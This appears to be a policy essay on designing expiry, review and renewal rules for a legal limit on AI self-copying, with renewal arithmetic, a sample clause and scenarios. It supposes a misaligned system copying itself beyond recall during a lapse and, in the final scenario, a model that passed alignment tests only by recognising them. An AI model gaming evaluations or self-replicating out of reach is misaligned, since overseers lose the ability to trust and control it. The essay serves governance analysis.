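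Finke rates seven ways of relaxing or ending an AI agreement, and none scores high on both accuracy (whether it tracks the real danger) and verifiability (whether everyone can tell it has been met). Progress in safety research is accurate but harder to verify, and a fixed date is the reverse. Finke recommends combining them. The agreement would end after five years, and in the meantime a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The weakness is that a government wanting an early end would only have to reject every proposal. There is little precedent to draw on, because none of the arms and environmental treaties Finke surveyed names a condition that would end it once its purpose was achieved.

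A trigger also needs a legal effect. Rost's proposed trigger for the state laws on AI personhood would only require legislators to review a law. A finding that a system is aligned could instead lift the limit on that system after a short delay, unless the legislature voted to keep the limit. The review body would need to replace test questions as developers trained their models on them, and *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* recommends some way of adjusting conditions as evidence changes. To keep officials from tightening the standard at will, the law could let them change the questions freely but require a vote to raise the pass mark.

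### Who reviews the limit

Post-legislative scrutiny means assessing what a law has done after it comes into force. It covers unintended effects as well as intended ones, according to the Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Post-legislative scrutiny*. In the British Parliament, it often depends on whether someone chooses to do it. The Hansard Society explains that members of Commons committees decide what to examine, while the House of Lords must agree as a whole to set up a special inquiry. Colonial America had a more regular system. By the mid-1770s, most of its legislatures had standing committees to report on the renewal of temporary laws, as Gersen notes.

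Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) argue in *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* that an expiry date is only as useful as the review attached to it. The first six-monthly debate on Britain's Coronavirus Act had 90 minutes to cover the whole Act. The government published reports every two months, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission complained that they gave minimal detail and left out the Act's effects on human rights. Molloy and colleagues want the law to state what expires and when, who reviews it and what the review must cover. They criticise a Canadian anti-terrorism law whose powers were to end on "the fifteenth sitting day of Parliament after December 31, 2006", a date that few citizens could work out.

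One model for a review body is the independent reviewer of Britain's terrorism prevention measures. The home secretary must appoint the reviewer, who reports on each calendar year. The home secretary must then put every report before Parliament. This guarantees a regular outside opinion. But the minister who uses the powers also picks the reviewer, reports are due only "as soon as reasonably practicable", and nothing happens to the powers if a report is critical.

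A review body for a copy limit would need more independence than that, starting with how its members are appointed. In *The Emergency Constitution*, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman (2004) would give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee an emergency. The opposition would nominate three candidates for the chair, and the governing party would choose one of them. Ackerman reasons that the opposition gains from exposing abuses. With a copy limit, however, AI companies may have more to hide than the government does, since they hold most of the evidence, and they can lobby both parties. Some seats should therefore go to scientists nominated by neither the government nor the companies.

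The review body should not be funded by licence fees, because it would lose that income when the limit ended. A fixed grant from general taxation, covering the whole term, would avoid this and make it harder for a displeased minister to cut the budget. The body's members should hold no shares in AI companies and should not work for the agency that issues licences. That agency has the best data, but Molloy and colleagues warn that agencies reviewing their own work may present it too favourably.

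A review body needs access to evidence as much as it needs independence. Ackerman would give the oversight committees complete and immediate access to government documents. Reviewers of a copy limit would also need the models' weights, training records and logs, and enough computing power to run their own tests. Otherwise they could only comment on results that a company had selected. This access would create a security risk, because someone could steal a model's weights from any additional place that holds them.

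The law must also deal with empty seats. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board lost its quorum when a president dismissed three members. To prevent this, members could stay on until their successors arrived, and a court or a national science academy could fill any seat left vacant for 90 days. The law could also forbid dismissal without good cause, but American courts may not uphold such a rule, so automatic replacement is the safer protection. If the body still could not meet, an existing auditor could publish the evidence in its place, so that the legislature would at least have it before voting.

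### Requests from AI systems

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, examine how American law might treat a dangerous AI system that was legally a person. They do not think any present system qualifies, and they don't recommend building one. They think such a system would have a right to continue existing, but that switching it off would not breach this right if its operator kept its weights and its state (the information needed to resume where it stopped). The system would only lose its liberty temporarily, as people in quarantine do. The law would favour suspension over deletion because courts generally require the least restrictive measure that will work.

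But a suspension that never ends is equivalent to deletion, so Alexander and Simon want a review at regular intervals, and suggest that the government should have to justify each continuation. It might have to show that no recent advance in alignment would solve the problem without harming the system's autonomy, and to spend a certain amount each year on finding a solution. Each AI person could name an agent in advance to speak for it while it was switched off, and a board of humans and AI persons would decide. Alexander and Simon also see a safety benefit, because a system that can expect to be switched on again has less reason to resist being switched off.

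Their argument applies only partly to a copy limit. A limit on new copies does not switch anyone off, and a copy that was never made has lost nothing. But a suspended system does not experience the delay, while a digital mind that is allowed to run but not to copy itself might be bothered by it every day. Regular review and a duty on the government to give reasons seem fair in both situations.

Alexander and Simon would count something as a person only if it had a robust inclination to act morally, as well as reasoning, autonomy and a lasting identity. But a system is under a copy limit because nobody can yet verify its aims, so it might not qualify for the review that could clear it. A copy limit could avoid this by letting a registered representative request a review without first proving that the system is a person, or even conscious.

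Such a right would need limits. A million copies of a model could otherwise send a million identical requests, so one request a year for each model would be enough. The representative should not work for the developer, whose interests might differ from the system's. A request would only oblige reviewers to look at the evidence, and would not itself be evidence. Putting AI systems on the board that decides would be premature while the board's main task is to find out which of them are aligned.

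### The arithmetic of renewal

*Approach with Caution* (2021) warns that sunset clauses and their reviews may fail to prevent normalisation, even though legislators add them for that purpose. Suppose a temporary limit has terms of *T* years, and the legislature renews it with probability *r* each time it is due to expire. The limit is certain to last one term, lasts a second with probability *r*, a third with probability *r*², and so on. Its expected life in years is *T*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = *T*/(1 − *r*).

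| Chance of each renewal | Expected life with two-year terms |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 years |
| 80% | 10 years |
| 90% | 20 years |
| 95% | 40 years |

If *r* is 0.9, slightly more than half of such limits would end by year 14, but a few would last much longer and raise the average to 20 years. Uncertainty about *r* raises the expected duration further. Someone who thinks *r* is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.98 should expect a limit to last 55 years, the average of 10 and 100. Putting the middle value of 0.89 into the formula would give only 18 years.

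Under the formula, a shorter term ends a limit sooner if *r* stays the same, but *r* may rise as *T* falls. Little changes in a year, so legislators who renewed a limit last year will probably renew it again. If cutting the term from two years to one raises *r* from 0.9 to 0.95, the expected life is still 20 years, and the legislature has to vote twice as often. A five-year term will usually include an election and a good deal of new research. If that lowered *r* to 0.6, the expected life would be 12.5 years, but a mistaken limit would last at least five. *r* may also change over the life of a limit, rising as people get used to it or falling as evidence accumulates.

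Capping the number of renewals has a more predictable effect. With two-year terms, *r* at 0.9 and at most three renewals, the limit's expected life is 2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about 6.9 years, and it cannot last more than eight. Poland's constitution has a strict cap, which allows an emergency to last 90 days with one extension of 60. Ackerman objects that the emergency must then end regardless of conditions in the country, which encourages a government to break the law. The five-year final limit in Britain's 1984 terrorism Act was more flexible, because Parliament could still pass a new Act.

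### Rising majorities

Ackerman's alternative, designed for emergencies after terrorist attacks, is to make each renewal harder to win. The government could act alone for a week or two, until the legislature met. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require a 60 per cent vote, the two after that 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent.

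If 65 per cent of legislators support the emergency throughout, they win the opening vote and the vote at 60 per cent but lose at 70, so the emergency ends after four or five months although nobody has changed sides. Under South Africa's constitution, the required majority never rises above 60 per cent, so the same supporters could extend an emergency there indefinitely. After the 1999 election, the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5 per cent, and could have done this without other parties' votes.

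Ackerman expects the rule to change behaviour well before the last vote. A government that will soon need its opponents' support has a reason to use its powers gently. Legislators who were afraid to oppose the emergency at the start can later say that they backed it twice and that it has gone on long enough.

If each term lasted two years, the same steps would end a copy limit with steady 65 per cent support after four years, when renewal would need 70 per cent. A little over a quarter of the whaling commission's members can keep its ban, whereas Ackerman's steps would let a minority end the limit. At the 70 per cent stage 31 of 100 senators could do so, and at the 80 per cent stage 21 could. AI companies might quite easily find 21 senators to vote against renewal. Rising thresholds also suit AI less well than terrorism. The risk of a second attack usually falls as the police find the plotters,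 but the danger from misaligned AI may grow as systems become more capable, so the limit could become hardest to renew when it was most needed.

Ackerman wanted these rules in a constitution, though he thought an ordinary American statute could adopt much of the design. But under a statute, a simple majority can usually pass a new copy limit after the old one lapses. A higher threshold is still useful as a condition for a quick vote, because supporters who can't reach 60 per cent would have to take a new bill through every stage of debate, where opponents could amend it.

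### Relaxing in steps

A legislature can set a partial limit or relax a limit in stages. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* concludes that a ban isn't required and favours combining preventive with protective measures. Finke would raise a cap on training in steps, and the committee on recombinant DNA relaxed its rules for the safest bacteria first. A limit on AI copying would naturally be relaxed first for the copies that are easiest to stop, those on a company's own monitored machines, and last for copies on machines that nobody supervises.

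Officials would need to know where the copies were. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal register of AI agents, including copies that other agents make. Each entry would name a person or company responsible for the agent, and whoever held the authority could withdraw the agent's permission to act. A register would make the early steps safer, but the most dangerous copies are the least likely to be registered.

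Loosening the limit in steps could also soften a missed deadline. If a legislature let the date pass because of a quarrel over something else, rather than voting against renewal, the law could keep the limit for another 90 days and then let the permitted number of copies triple every three months until a vote took place. That would be an 81-fold increase in a year. A slower rise might not loosen the limit in practice if hardware capacity kept growing about 25-fold a year. Both sides would have a reason to hold the vote, and the controls would not all end suddenly.

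### Copies that nobody can recall

Some people would reject automatic expiry. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty with no expiry date. A country could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but other countries could still act against that country if there were credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. The drafters fear that if one country left to race ahead, others would follow.

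The argument is at least as strong for copies that spread beyond their operator's control. A legislature can restore a tax credit a month after a sunset clause ends it by accident, but if a copy limit lapses the same way, a misaligned system may use that month to copy itself to places where nobody can find it. Blycha and colleagues cite a report of October 2026 in which Anthropic's researchers concluded that AI models may be able to replicate themselves without access to a data centre. *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* also advises stricter exit conditions where a change would be hard to reverse.

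Repeated deadlines also increase the risk of an accidental lapse. If the limit has a 5 per cent chance of lapsing by accident at each deadline, the chance of at least one accidental lapse over ten deadlines is 40 per cent. The formula for a limit's expected life does not reflect why a renewal failed, so a design can look successful because it ends limits for bad reasons.

Limits on AI copies that nobody could recall should continue by default, with a compulsory vote every two years so that supporters have to defend them. A rule that never expires can outlast its purpose, as the whaling moratorium has. It also offers less protection than it seems to, because companies can lobby for repeal at any time. But these drawbacks are less serious than losing control of a misaligned system for good. Automatic expiry is reasonable for limits on other copies, where a mistake can still be corrected.

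### A sample clause

In plain words, a clause that combines these rules might read:

1. This limit exists only to guard against misaligned AI systems. The legislature may not renew it for any other reason.
2. The limit ends after two years. The legislature may renew it for two years at a time, at most three times. The first renewal takes a simple majority and later ones take 60 per cent.
3. Nine months before each end date, the review body publishes its evidence, its test results, the requests it has refused and its reasons.
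4. When the review body certifies that a model is aligned, the limit on that model ends 60 days later unless the legislature votes to keep it. Owners may then copy the model on registered machines, and the model may copy itself there.
5. An owner or a model's registered representative may ask for certification once a year. The review body must answer within 90 days and give reasons.
6. If the legislature has not voted by an end date, the limit continues for 90 days. After that the permitted number of copies triples every three months until the legislature votes.
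7. All orders made under the limit end when it does.
8. Nobody may copy a model to machines where its operator cannot stop the copies. This rule continues until the legislature repeals it, and the legislature must vote on it every two years.
9. If the review body finds a new danger, the government may restore the limit for 60 days. Operators must then stop the extra copies but keep what they need to restart them. Only the legislature can extend this period.

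The fourth rule treats owners and AI systems alike, so that companies don't win an exemption for themselves while everybody forgets the ban on self-replication. The seventh rule prevents a continuation like that of Section 702.

### The clause in three futures

Suppose first that researchers learn to verify alignment, and the review body certifies a model 14 months after the limit begins. The limit on that model should end two months later. But 55 per cent of legislators want to keep it because they are worried about jobs. The clause forbids renewal for that reason, but they can say they still have doubts about safety, and a court would be unlikely to question their motives. They block the certification and win the first renewal. At the end of the fourth year they fall short of the 60 per cent needed to renew again, and the limit lapses 32 months later than it should have. They can still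 pass a law that is openly about jobs. A digital mind that wanted copies on unsupervised machines might wait much longer, because the eighth rule has no expiry date.

In a second scenario, the evidence stays disputed. The review body splits four to three and certifies nothing, while support in the legislature holds at 65 per cent. The limit passes all three renewals and ends after eight years, unless its supporters pass a new Act. Under Ackerman's full set of thresholds, it would have ended after four years. Neither date depends on whether the systems are safe. If support had slipped to 58 per cent in the fourth year, the limit would have ended with the dispute unresolved, and the only remaining protection would have been the ban on copies that nobody could stop. The clause does guarantee that legislators see the published evidence before each vote, including any sign that nobody is doing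 the research that could resolve the dispute.

The hardest case is a danger that appears after the limit has ended. Suppose five million copies of a certified model are running when it turns out that the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests. Under Ackerman's plan, the majority needed for a new emergency falls only gradually after the old one ends, so a legislature that had just failed to reach 70 per cent would at first need 70 per cent again. This stops a government from restarting an emergency the day after losing a vote, but it would be a serious mistake for a copy limit. The ninth rule lets the government act at once and then requires only a simple majority. Storing the stopped copies should be affordable, because exact copies share one set of weights and the operator has to save only the state of each.

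Stopping them requires equipment that is already in place. *The Closing Window* (2026) is about how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. It considers a plan to gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track the production of new chips. People could still run today's systems, but if catastrophically dangerous ones appeared, governments would also have to monitor how those ran, even on small clusters. If the register and monitoring ended when a copy limit expired, the limit could not be restored within 60 days. A legislature would therefore have to keep both permanently, and later governments could use the record of who runs which AI systems, and where, for purposes unrelated to alignment.
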